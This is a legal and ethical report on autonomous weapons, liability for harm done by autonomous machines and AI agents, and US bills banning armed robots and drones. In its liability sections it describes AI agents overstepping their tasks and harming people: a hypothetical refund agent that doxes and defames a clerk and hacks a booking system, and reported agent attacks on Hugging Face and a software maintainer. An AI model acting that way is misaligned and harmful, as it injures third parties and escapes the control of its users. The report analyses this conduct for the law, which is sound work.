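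The school can also make the dilemma rarer. A teacher who sees the gunman on a camera could mark him on her screen, and the drone could then follow and spray him even if it lost its link to the distant pilots. A human would still have judged that man on that occasion. The dilemma would remain only if nobody on site could see him, or if nobody who could was free to mark him.

### Which objections would a better machine answer?

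In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn campaigners that if they object to these weapons for being inaccurate, a weapon that can tell civilians from fighters becomes acceptable. They therefore recommend putting dignity first. The objection Sharkey considers strongest, that machines lack the understanding to judge people, would also fail if machines improved enough, though she doubts they ever will. Birnbacher's concern about dread would weaken too if people had good reason to trust the machines.

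Sparrow's argument weakens as mistakes become rarer, but accuracy alone cannot defeat it. It would fail if someone could fairly take responsibility for the remaining mistakes. The arguments from right reasons and from mercy apply to any machine that lacks an inner life, however accurate, but their proponents or most sympathetic critics accept that other considerations can outweigh them. These arguments provide a permanent reason to prefer a human when one is available, but they do not justify a permanent ban.

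Only Heyns's argument from dignity and Asaro's from the duty to decide rule out autonomous force in every case, and Asaro's clearly does so only for force that may kill. Both assume that a person is entitled to human judgement even when a machine would reach the same verdict. This assumption is most convincing in a siege or an empty warehouse, where someone has time to look and perhaps to relent, and least convincing in the classroom doorway, where insisting on human judgement would get the pupils killed.

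## Who is responsible when an autonomous machine injures someone?

Sparrow's objection to weapons that choose their own targets depends on the claim that nobody can fairly be held responsible for their mistakes. Courts decide narrower questions, such as whether a particular person committed a crime or owes the victim money, and the answers to these often differ.

Suppose the home sentry in Case B sprays the neighbour who has smelled gas. He has an asthma attack, falls down the back steps and breaks his hip. In Case D, the refund agent publishes the airline clerk's address beside a false claim that he steals from passengers. Strangers turn up at his house, and a doctor diagnoses an anxiety disorder.

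### Crimes by the people behind the machine

A crime usually requires a guilty act and a guilty state of mind. Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) proposed three models for finding both when a machine causes the harm. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, a Bar News article for Australian barristers, describes his work as among the more influential in the field.

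Under the "perpetration-via-another" model, the machine is only a tool, and whoever uses it is liable as if they had done the act themselves. This fits well when a householder's machine sprays a neighbour who comes in at night, because the householder meant to spray anyone who did so, even if he never thought about the neighbour. If he says he meant to spray only burglars, a prosecutor can argue recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. He would struggle to deny that if he had given the neighbour a key before arming the back door.

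If he never thought of the risk but a reasonable person would have, he was only negligent. English law has no general offence of injuring someone through negligence, though killing someone through gross negligence is manslaughter. So his guilt could depend on whether the neighbour survives the asthma attack.

The refund customer only wanted her money, so she was not using the agent as a tool to harm anyone. Hallevy's "natural-probable-consequence" model covers people who did not intend the offence but should have foreseen it as a likely result. Those who intended no crime are guilty only of offences that a person can commit through negligence, while those who intended a different crime may be guilty of the extra one too. If the customer had told the agent to break into the booking system, and it had also published the clerk's address, she might be guilty of both offences.

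This reasoning is controversial even when everyone involved is human. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court decided that foreseeing an accomplice's further crime is only evidence of intending it. The customer also asked for nothing illegal, and carelessness is not enough to convict her except under a few laws, such as Britain's harassment act.

Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, expects it to be hard to attribute an AI agent's apparent intent to the company that built it (quoted in *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees, arguing that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could plead ignorance (reported in Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026).

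Kajunju's argument works for recklessness, because a developer that has seen several attacks is aware of the risk of another, but it works less well for crimes that require intent.

### Why nobody punishes the machine

Under Hallevy's "direct liability" model, a court would convict the machine itself. He argued that its sensors can supply what the law calls knowledge and its goal can supply intent, so the ordinary definitions of most offences could apply to it. He also suggested equivalents for the usual sentences, such as deleting the software or switching it off for a fixed time. In the preface to a later book, Hallevy seemed more hesitant. He wrote that perhaps the law should not punish machines yet, but that this "odd consequence" of punishing them is inevitable unless the basic definitions of criminal law change.

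No legal system seems to have arrested a machine. The nearest case was in 2015, when Swiss police seized an art project, a program that spent a weekly allowance of bitcoin on random purchases from an online black market. It had bought ecstasy pills. The police later returned the project, and prosecutors charged nobody.

A machine could meet the definition of an offence without deserving punishment. A six-year-old can take a wallet on purpose, but the law excuses him because he does not properly understand that it is wrong. Punishing the refund agent would also achieve very little. Deleting it would not deter other copies of the same model, and the customer could set up a new one the same day.

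Supporters of punishing machines argue that courts already convict companies, which are also artificial. But a fine on a company affects its shareholders and managers, who can change what the company does. Convicting a machine would mostly help the people behind it claim that the court had already dealt with the culprit.

### Negligence, and an excuse that California removed

A victim suing for money has an easier task than a prosecutor, because a civil court needs only to find the claim more likely true than not, and proof of carelessness is often enough.

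The neighbour hardly needs to prove carelessness, because the older law on dangerous devices probably favours a lawful visitor like him. But the clerk must show that somebody owed him ordinary care, failed to take it and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The customer will answer that she used a refund agent to get a refund. A jury may find nothing careless in that unless she had seen the agent threaten somebody before or had switched off its safeguards.

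The developer is in a weaker position, because agents' attacks on strangers have been public knowledge since early 2026. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's complaint that the state had singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. That may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but a problem that every major laboratory has identified is foreseeable.

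The nature of the clerk's harm may be a bigger obstacle to his claim than the developer's conduct, because American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely mental harm caused by carelessness. Defamation law protects his reputation more directly, but he must still show that whoever is responsible for the post was at least negligent. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented. The only person who read it had not believed it. The clerk has a better case because the agent posted its accusation publicly and strangers acted on it.

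An injured person could avoid the question of carelessness if the AI agent counted as an employee, because employers pay for wrongs that their staff commit at work. Johnson reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in accounts of the Hugging Face attack would produce something like a confession. Courts cannot simply make that substitution. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, because only a person can be an agent in the legal sense.

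Some defendants have argued that they aren't responsible because the machine acted independently. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay $812.02. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to rule out this defense, cites the case. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defense.

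California Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It bars them from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). Two business groups objected to the bill because this might keep out relevant evidence. The final version lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

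In a Californian court, the refund customer cannot defend herself by saying that the agent did it and she didn't, but she can still argue that no reasonable person would expect a refund agent to attack a clerk. That argument is nearly the same and might succeed. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A campaign group that supported the bill accepted that it would not make a victim's case any easier to prove.

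### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if he took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to keeping wild animals and to unusual activities that stay highly dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting with explosives. Jack Nelson, a software company's security chief, told the Associated Press, in an article the Los Angeles Times carried, that AI developers might resemble the owner of a tiger who left the cage unlocked. The law is stricter than his comparison suggests, since a tiger's keeper generally pays even if he locked the cage.

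A court could extend this rule to armed sentries or to tests of hacking agents, but neither fits neatly. A householder can remove most of the sentry's danger by not arming it at a door that people use, but no such precaution makes blasting safe. The rule also mainly covers physical harm, so it would not help the clerk. England's related rule on dangerous things that escape from land excludes personal injury.

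Product liability depends mainly on whether the product was defective. An important recent verdict concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

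McGee admitted fault and settled with the victims. In August 2025, a jury nevertheless found Tesla 33 per cent responsible (Carscoops, 2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Curley (2026) reported in November, in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, that Tesla's appeal blames the driver's recklessness.

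Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides, by contrast, was a third party. The neighbour and the clerk are third parties too, since neither chose the machine or decided how to use it.

American courts have not settled whether pure software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a 14-year-old had used before he killed himself, and the parties later settled. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes strict liability claims over design and warnings. Another 2026 suit, reported in Watwe's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), may clarify what a developer owes to people its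 users might harm.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and they cannot exclude this liability by contract. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. Sentries and agents placed on the market by then stay under a 1985 directive that left unclear whether it covered software.

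A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it and what effect its ability to keep learning may have. A sentry made to guard back doors that sprays anyone who opens the door would probably be defective.

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be a daunting task against an AI company. The directive helps him in several ways:

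- Once his claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. An agent that harasses a clerk to get a refund seems a good example.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

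The company can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though the incidents of 2026 have made that much harder to argue for agents. It can't escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect lies in software it still controls.

The directive covers only some kinds of loss:

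| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| The neighbour's broken hip | Yes |
| His smashed spectacles | Yes |
| The clerk's diagnosed anxiety disorder | Yes, with the financial losses that result from it |
| The clerk's distress or lost reputation, without an illness | No |
| The airline's corrupted booking data | No, because it is not a natural person and the data are professional |

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody developed or supplied commercially. It also does not cover a sentry that a householder built for himself, although an injured neighbour could still sue him under ordinary national law. A firm that bolts a spray canister to someone else's robot and sells the modified robot counts as the manufacturer.

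### Injuries by police machines

Americans usually sue state and local police under section 1983, a federal statute of 1871 that covers violations of constitutional rights. An officer who steered a robot can plead qualified immunity, and may well succeed while so few earlier cases involve armed robots.

If the robot used force without a human decision, the victim may do better to sue the city than an officer. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely because it employed the offender. This rule usually protects cities, which cannot claim qualified immunity. But an autonomous robot applies settings that the police department chose in advance, and those look much more like a policy than one officer's bad decision. The victim might therefore have a stronger claim against the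 city than someone shot by an officer would, but must still prove that the force was unconstitutional and, if the policy was lawful in itself, that the city ignored an obvious risk.

Section 1983 does not cover federal agencies such as ICE, and the Supreme Court has almost eliminated equivalent suits against individual federal officers. Victims can sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the Act has many exceptions. *Martin v. United States* (2025) arose after an FBI team raided the wrong house near Atlanta because its leader had relied on a satellite navigation device. The Supreme Court revived the family's claim but left a lower court to decide whether the government was immune because its agents had been exercising discretion. Choosing which robot to buy and how to configure it seems even more discretionary than the agents' conduct in that raid.

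Human rights law requires the state to investigate a potentially unlawful killing promptly, independently and thoroughly, and a chance to sue is not enough. The European Court of Human Rights developed this duty from *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), a case about three IRA members whom British soldiers shot in Gibraltar. The investigation must be capable of leading to the identification and punishment of those responsible. Police would therefore have to keep the robot's sensor records and the exact version of its software, and investigators would need access even if the manufacturer called them trade secrets. A state can fulfil this duty without finding anyone to punish, because the duty concerns the quality of the investigation.

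### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning follows rules that neither its maker nor its operator wrote, so neither can fairly be blamed. In his view, society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

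There is barely a gap in responsibility in Case B, because the householder could predict that his sentry would spray whoever came in. Suppose instead that the sentry learns from experience, and after three months it classes the neighbour as an intruder because he visits only after dark. Nobody programmed or foresaw this mistake, and the householder could not control it. But he still chose to go away and leave on a machine that hurts anyone it classes as an intruder, when he could have made sure that its mistakes hurt nobody.

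Case D comes much closer to what Matthias had in mind. The customer was using the agent for an innocent purpose and did not expect it to hurt anyone. The developer knew that agents sometimes attack people, but not that this one would. Perhaps both were slightly careless, or perhaps neither was. Even if the developer tested too little, that fault seems small beside the harm to the clerk. Small faults could already cause great harm, as when a driver glances at his phone for a second and kills someone, but when a software agent injures a person, it may be that nobody was careless.

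But Matthias's argument is about blame, and strict product liability does not depend on it. A victim can recover damages even from a company that was careful, which closes most of the financial gap. Strict liability still leaves what the legal philosopher John Danaher called the "retribution gap" in 2016. Injured people want to see a wrongdoer punished, and if the machine cannot be one, they may press for the punishment of a scapegoat, such as the customer.

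### What closing it costs

Strict liability is hard on a company that could not reasonably have prevented the harm. A manufacturers' association made a similar complaint about the Tesla verdict, arguing that it punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers, which like the manufacturers' group has money at stake, answered that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

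The better defence of strict liability is that somebody has to bear the loss. If the developer doesn't, the clerk does, and he had no say and made no profit. The developer can buy insurance and charge each subscriber slightly more. This does not justify making the customer strictly liable, because she could lose her house over a refund request.

How the law divides the damages also matters. Suppose the neighbour's injuries cost him £100,000, and the householder is 70 per cent to blame and the sentry's maker 30 per cent. If the maker owes only its own share, as Tesla did in Florida, it pays £30,000 and the neighbour must pursue the householder for the rest. Home insurance often excludes injuries that the policyholder intended, so the householder may not have the money. Under the European directive, the maker owes the full £100,000 if the sentry was defective, and must try to recover the householder's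 share. This is less fair to the maker but much better for the neighbour, who did nothing wrong.

### Who would still recover nothing?

The clerk might get nothing if he has no diagnosed illness and cannot prove that anyone was careless. He would also have nobody to sue if the agent's operator were anonymous and the software free and non-commercial. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, never learned the full name of the man whose agent attacked him.

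The airline may also have trouble suing the developer. The US computer-misuse statute lets hacking victims sue for damages, and Cohen and colleagues think claims based on recklessness might succeed. But the statute bars claims for negligent software design, which may be the best description of what the developer did wrong.

The two big Californian cases against OpenAI would not compensate those its agents harmed, including Hugging Face, either. The state brought one, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, brought the other. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the group's claimed loss is the work it diverted to the incident. Both cases rely on California's unfair competition law, under which courts can order a company to change its conduct or return money it took, but not to pay damages.

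The European directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims when the liable company is insolvent or no company is liable under the directive. Britain has a similar scheme for road accidents. The Motor Insurers' Bureau uses money from insured drivers' premiums to pay people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. No country seems to have an equivalent for victims of anonymous software agents.

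## What do American bans on armed robots prohibit, and whom do they exempt?

Bans on armed robots aim to prevent injuries by keeping weapons off the machines, whereas damages and prosecutions come after somebody is hurt. American legislators have mostly passed such bans for drones. Hardly any rules cover robots that roll or walk, apart from San Francisco's ban on robots using deadly force. The bills that would cover both kinds of machine differ most in whom they exempt. One in New York would let only police and soldiers arm robots, while another would forbid only the police from doing so.

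### Armed drones under federal law

Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids anyone to operate a drone armed with a dangerous weapon unless the head of the Federal Aviation Administration has authorised it. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000. Aviation law generally counts public bodies as persons, so a police department would apparently also need permission to fly a drone with a gun.

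Congress borrowed its definition of a dangerous weapon from the law on weapons in federal buildings. The definition covers anything that is used to kill or seriously injure people, or that could readily do so. Guns and grenades clearly qualify, but Tasers and pepper spray are less certain. In 2022 a man who had sprayed police officers at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 pleaded guilty to assaulting them with a dangerous weapon, though under a different statute. A company that sells pepper-spray drones would argue that its product is meant to stop people without seriously injuring them. No court seems to have decided whether a Taser or pepper spray on a drone counts as a dangerous weapon.

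The section does not apply to ground robots, or to someone who builds an armed drone and never flies it. In 2026 Senator Jim Justice introduced a bill that would encourage armed police drones through a pilot programme for drones with non-lethal devices.

### What the states have added

Operating a weaponised drone has been a felony in Wisconsin since 2014, punishable by up to six years in prison. The statute exempts members of the armed forces and the National Guard on duty, but not the police. Vermont forbids people to equip a drone with a dangerous or deadly weapon or to fire a projectile from one.

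Florida forbids people to possess or operate a drone with a weapon attached, and its code lists tear-gas guns and chemical devices as weapons. Yet the state has paid for drones that carry pepper spray at Deltona High School. Perhaps the state's lawyers think that the legal definition of a weapon leaves out ordinary pepper spray, or that another provision permits the drones.

North Dakota's 2015 law applies only to the police. Rick Becker, the state representative who wrote the bill, wanted to ban all weapons on police drones. After a police association lobbied against this, legislators narrowed the ban to lethal weapons. The amendment removed the part of the bill that would have mattered most, because police have shown far more interest in drones with Tasers or gas than in drones with guns. Headlines calling North Dakota the first state to legalise police drones with Tasers were a little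 misleading, because no state law had forbidden them before.

Other states kept the broader ban:

- Virginia forbids state and local law enforcement agencies to deploy a weaponised drone, with an exception for operations at the spaceport and naval facilities on Wallops Island.
- Minnesota has barred police from equipping drones with weapons since 2020.
- Illinois adopted a ban in 2023 that covers chemical irritants, impact projectiles and any other weapon, lethal or not.

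These laws contradict Guariglia's claim of November 2026 that no laws protect residents from policing with armed drones and robots. Chicago residents have legal protection from armed police drones, and Fargo residents have it from lethal ones only. The claim is much closer to the truth for ground robots, which none of these statutes covers, and it is fair for less-lethal police drones in most of the country. Much of the newer legislation on police drones is about searches. An Ohio law of 2026, for example, requires a warrant for a drone search wherever police would need one to search in person (Police1, *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions*, 2026).

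### California's veto

California came close to a general ban. Assemblywoman Akilah Weber's bill, AB 2681, would have made it an infraction to manufacture, modify, sell, transfer or operate a robotic device equipped with a weapon. An infraction is the state's lowest class of offence and carries no jail time. The bill deliberately made no exception for the police, according to Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024). Both chambers passed it unanimously, but the governor vetoed it.

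Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He wrote that he supported sensible limits on drones, but that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to deliver less-lethal force against armed suspects who have barricaded themselves in, either to drive them into the open or to protect officers from them. Police Magazine, a trade magazine for officers, said this repeated the police lobby's argument almost word for word.

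Newsom's example is reasonable, since an officer who delivers tear gas at the door may be shot. But it involves a remote-controlled machine, less-lethal force and a suspect who is already armed and cornered, and a short exception for that situation would have met his objection. A California governor cannot amend a bill, so he had to accept or reject this one whole, and his veto also left the state without a specific ban on private citizens arming their robots. The legislature had just passed the bill without opposition and could have overridden him with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, but it has not overridden a veto for more than forty years.

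### New York's opposite bills

New York's Responsible Robotics Act (S3133) would ban selling, modifying or operating robots and drones that carry firearms, stun guns, chemical agents, lasers or explosives, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. It would exempt the police and the military, so a police department could still mount a rifle on a robot dog but a hobbyist could not.

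The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3049* (2025) would apply only to police agencies. It would bar them from authorising the use, or threatened use, of a robot armed with any weapon, including one that causes only non-lethal injury. Police also could not use any robot, even an unarmed one, in any way that "can potentially cause injury" or for surveillance, which the bill defines as "any observation or monitoring of civilians".

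Read literally, that would end most police use of robots. It would cover the unarmed drone in Chula Vista whose operator saw that a man's "gun" was a cigarette lighter, because the drone was observing a civilian. It could also cover bomb-disposal robots, which can injure somebody if their work goes wrong, because the bill has no exception for bombs. Its sponsors, Senators Jabari Brisport and Julia Salazar, may think these losses worth accepting, but the surveillance clause makes the ban on weapons much harder to pass. Earlier versions failed in the two previous legislative terms, and in spring 2025 this one was still in committee. Neither New York bill appears to have passed since, and both will lapse at the end of the current term unless legislators act first.

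In 2021, New York City council members Ben Kallos and Vanessa Gibson proposed a bill to ban armed police robots. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended it as a model for other places, but it did not become law. Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced a similar bill, called the Asimov Act, on 30 April 2026, according to SamSearch's *New York City Council Advances Legislation to Ban Armed Police Robots*. The name presumably refers to the novelist Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots may not injure human beings.

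Gutiérrez's bill would forbid the New York police to use or threaten to use an armed robot, or to use any robot in a way likely to cause physical injury. Department policy already forbids officers to arm robots. Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, told CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* that the bill would make that rule permanent. That would be a gain, because a police commissioner can rewrite a policy without asking the council. But Gutiérrez said the bill would not apply to drones, which the department flies regularly.

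### The Massachusetts bill, clause by clause

The most developed proposal is in Massachusetts, where legislators have filed similar bills in every session since 2017. The state House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026. Michael Day, chair of the Judiciary Committee, told the House that the state should not wait for a tragedy. According to the Daily Hampshire Gazette, he cited a Tennessee man who was preparing to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb and an Arizona teenager who went to prison for planning to explode a drone at a Pride parade. The authorities caught both under existing laws. The bill would matter more when someone has armed a robot but nobody can prove what he means to do with it.

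Clause (a) of the definitions in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* covers any device that has the power of "locomotion, navigation, movement or flight" and works away from the person who operates or supervises it. The device may respond to commands, sensor data or both. Drones count, and so do remote-controlled bomb-disposal robots, which the ISO definition of a robot might leave out. Because the ban does not depend on autonomy, a prosecutor would not have to prove whether a human or the software chose the target, and an owner could not make an armed robot legal by changing its settings. The drawback is that the bill also forbids remote-controlled weapons, to which many of the moral objections to autonomous force do not apply.

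The bill defines a weapon as any device designed to threaten, kill, incapacitate or physically injure a person. Its examples include firearms, irritants, impact projectiles, lasers and explosives, so it covers less-lethal weapons too. The word "designed" may lead to disputes. The company that sells the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower, advertises it for jobs such as clearing snow and managing vegetation, and a defendant could argue that a flamethrower for melting snow is not designed to hurt anyone. The prosecutor could reply that anyone who sees the robot approaching feels threatened, but that concerns its effect more than its design.

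Clause (b) of the Massachusetts bill would make it a crime to knowingly manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robotic device that carries a weapon. A first offender would serve at least 18 months, without probation or parole before then, and could get up to five years. A fourth conviction would bring ten to fifteen years. Since possession is enough, a hobbyist who fixed a can of pepper spray to a small rover and left it in his garage would face the same minimum as someone who mounted a machine gun on one. California's bill would have fined the hobbyist. The Massachusetts minimum makes sense for the machine gun but seems very harsh for the pepper spray, and the judge could not reduce it.

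Clause (c) would also make it a crime to use any robotic device, armed or not, to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain a person. The maximum penalty for a first offence would be two and a half years in jail and a $1,000 fine. The clause would apply "whether or not acting under color of law", so it would cover officials on duty as well as private citizens. Police could not use a robot to pin a suspect against a wall, and a security firm could not use one to hold a burglar until its guard arrived. Even gentle restraint would be banned, although brief restraint is easier to defend morally than injury.

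Under clause (d), the bill exempts the Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence companies working within the scope of a military contract. The attorney general could also grant waivers for other defence work, for testing ways to stop robots from being armed, and for solely educational or entertainment purposes. A film crew could therefore apply for a waiver, but private security firms and householders generally could not.

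Under the police exception in clause (e), officers could possess or operate an armed robot to dispose of bombs, or to destroy property when somebody faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They could also test such robots and train with them. The exception does not mention force against people. If a man in a flat is about to shoot a hostage, officers could use a robot to blow the door off, but not to spray him.

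Summaries of the bill often omit this distinction. The Daily Hampshire Gazette wrote that police could use weaponised robots "for bomb disposal or imminent threats", and a legal analysis on Mondaq gives a similar account. The House Speaker's announcement, Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026), mentions only "exemptions for law enforcement agencies". Someone who read only these summaries would think the bill would let police repeat the Dallas killing, when it would make that a crime.

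The exception still has weak points. An explosive that opens a door can also kill whoever is standing behind it, and the text sets no minimum distance from people. It also does not require a human to decide when the robot uses its weapon on the door, so police could use an autonomous machine under the exception. The training clause, (iii), seems to contain a drafting error, since it refers to the uses permitted by "clauses (ii) and (iii)", which includes itself. The drafters probably meant (i) and (ii), because the current wording does not clearly cover practice for bomb disposal.

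**Warrants, clause (f).** Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot onto private property, or to track or watch someone with it, whenever an officer would need one to do the same. The clause covers only robots that carry a weapon or a disrupter, the tool that bomb squads use to break up a suspected bomb. It doesn't cover ordinary camera drones, although Day told the House that it would apply to any drone or robot.

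**Lawsuits, reports and regulations, clauses (g) to (i).** Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for damages or a court order and recover legal fees if they won. Police would report each quarter on every use of an armed robot, giving its time, target, objective and permitted reason, and the state would publish the reports once a year. Police would not have to report whether anybody was hurt or whether a human or the software triggered the weapon, so the published reports would not show a shift towards autonomy. The public safety secretary would write detailed rules on police use and could perhaps require both details.

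### Why it has not passed

Representatives of Boston Dynamics, the industry group MassRobotics and a trade association for uncrewed vehicles testified in favour of the Senate version of the bill in July 2025, Mondaq reports. Boston Dynamics had already signed the 2022 pledge not to arm general-purpose robots. A criminal law would also apply to customers and resellers, whom the pledge does not bind.

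The Senate Committee on Ways and Means received the Senate's version in September 2025, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.1208* (2025). H.5444 went to the same committee after the House vote and was still there in mid-July 2026. The Senate has supported a robot ban before, adding one to an economic development bill in 2024, according to Senator Michael Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences, Climate Tech, A.I*, but that ban never became law.

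Before the formal session ended on 31 July 2026, Mintz (2026) suggested that legislators might pass the ban as a separate bill or as part of that year's economic development bill. After that date, a separate bill depends mainly on informal sessions, where one member's objection can stop it. The economic development bill has better prospects because of new rules. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) explains that legislators can still hold formal votes on bills that the two chambers have sent to a conference committee to negotiate a common text.

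The Senate's economic development bill went to a conference committee in September, but it is unclear whether it includes the robot ban. Boston 25 News' *Mass. senator says Beacon Hill ‘paralysis’ is delaying energy affordability bill* (2026) reported that 13 bills were stuck in conference in late November. Any bill still unfinished when the session ends on 5 January 2027 dies. The robot ban won all but one vote in the House, but there is no sign that it has become law, and its supporters may soon have to start again.

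### The measures side by side

| Measure | Device and weapon | Forbidden | Exempt | Penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal section 363 | Drone; weapon that can kill or seriously injure | Flying it | Anyone the regulator authorises | Up to $25,000, civil | In force |
| Wisconsin | Drone; any weapon | Operating it | Armed forces, National Guard | Up to six years in prison | In force |
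| North Dakota | Drone; lethal weapon | Police use | Less-lethal weapons | Not a separate crime | In force |
| Illinois | Drone; any weapon | Police use | No police exception for weapons | Not a separate crime | In force |
| California AB 2681 | Robot or drone; any weapon | Making, selling, modifying, operating | No police exception | Infraction | Vetoed |
| New York S3049 | Robot or drone; any weapon | Police use, including unarmed surveillance | None | None stated | Not passed |
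| Massachusetts H.5444 | Robot or drone; any weapon | Making, selling, owning, operating | Military; police for bombs and property | At least 18 months | Passed by House only |

New York State's S3133 and New York City's Asimov Act are also still proposals. S3133 would apply only to civilians. The Asimov Act would apply only to the city's police and would not cover drones.

### The four test cases under the Massachusetts bill

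In Case A, an officer steers a robot to a barricaded gunman and fires its weapon at him. The Massachusetts bill would make this a crime whether the weapon was a bomb, a Taser or tear gas. Newsom's example would be a crime too, so a governor who shared his view would probably veto this bill as well. The officer would face the same 18-month minimum as a civilian, unless a court accepted a defence such as necessity. Few prosecutors would be eager to bring that case after a siege like the one in Dallas. If they will not enforce the ban against police, it will restrict officers less than its wording suggests, and the right to sue may matter more than the prison sentence.

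Whether the bill covers Case B, the sentry above the back door, depends on how the machine is built. A spray nozzle screwed to the wall has no locomotion, navigation or flight and hardly any movement, so the bill probably does not cover it. If the householder mounted the nozzle on a motor that turned it to follow people, a court might call that "movement". If he put it on a wheeled robot, the bill would clearly apply. The danger to the neighbour who smelled gas is about the same in all three versions. A fixed device would still fall under the older law on traps, which treats spray more leniently than guns.

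The school drones of Case C would be illegal even though a pilot decides whether to spray, because pepper spray is an irritant and the bill has no exemption for schools. Parents might reasonably ask why the state should forbid something that could stop a gunman, and the bill's supporters could answer that no published test shows that the drones work. That is a good reason to be cautious, but a permanent ban would also prevent a supervised trial. The attorney general could waive the ban for a trial only if it was for education, entertainment or military work.

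The bill does not cover Case D, because every measure in the table concerns a physical machine and a software agent that publishes a clerk's address or breaks into an airline's booking system has no body. The harassment offence in clause (c) requires a robotic device. If the agent sent a robot to follow the clerk home, the offence would apply only if a person had knowingly used the robot for that purpose. If the agent had chosen to send the robot itself, prosecutors would have the same trouble finding a guilty mind as they have with hacking.

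### Where the Electronic Frontier Foundation would go further

EFF wants rules that stop police from using drones or robots to cause any bodily harm. Its June 2026 list of harms includes pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers and "kinetic strikes", in which the machine itself hits someone. EFF also wants cities and states not to buy weaponised machines, and it wants limits on harm done with general-purpose ones.

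Most existing laws fail to meet at least one of these demands. Illinois's law doesn't cover ground robots, and San Francisco's doesn't cover less-lethal force. The Massachusetts bill comes closest to meeting them all, and its ban on possession would have much of the same effect as a ban on buying. It is weakest on strikes by the robot itself. A drone that rams someone may not be "equipped or mounted with a weapon" if it carries nothing, though ordinary assault law would often apply. The Asimov Act handles this better for ground robots because it forbids any use likely to injure.

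A council could also enforce a ban on buying armed robots more easily than a ban on using them, because checking a purchase order is simpler than judging a siege afterwards. But only a rule on use would have covered the Dallas killing, because the police armed that robot themselves.

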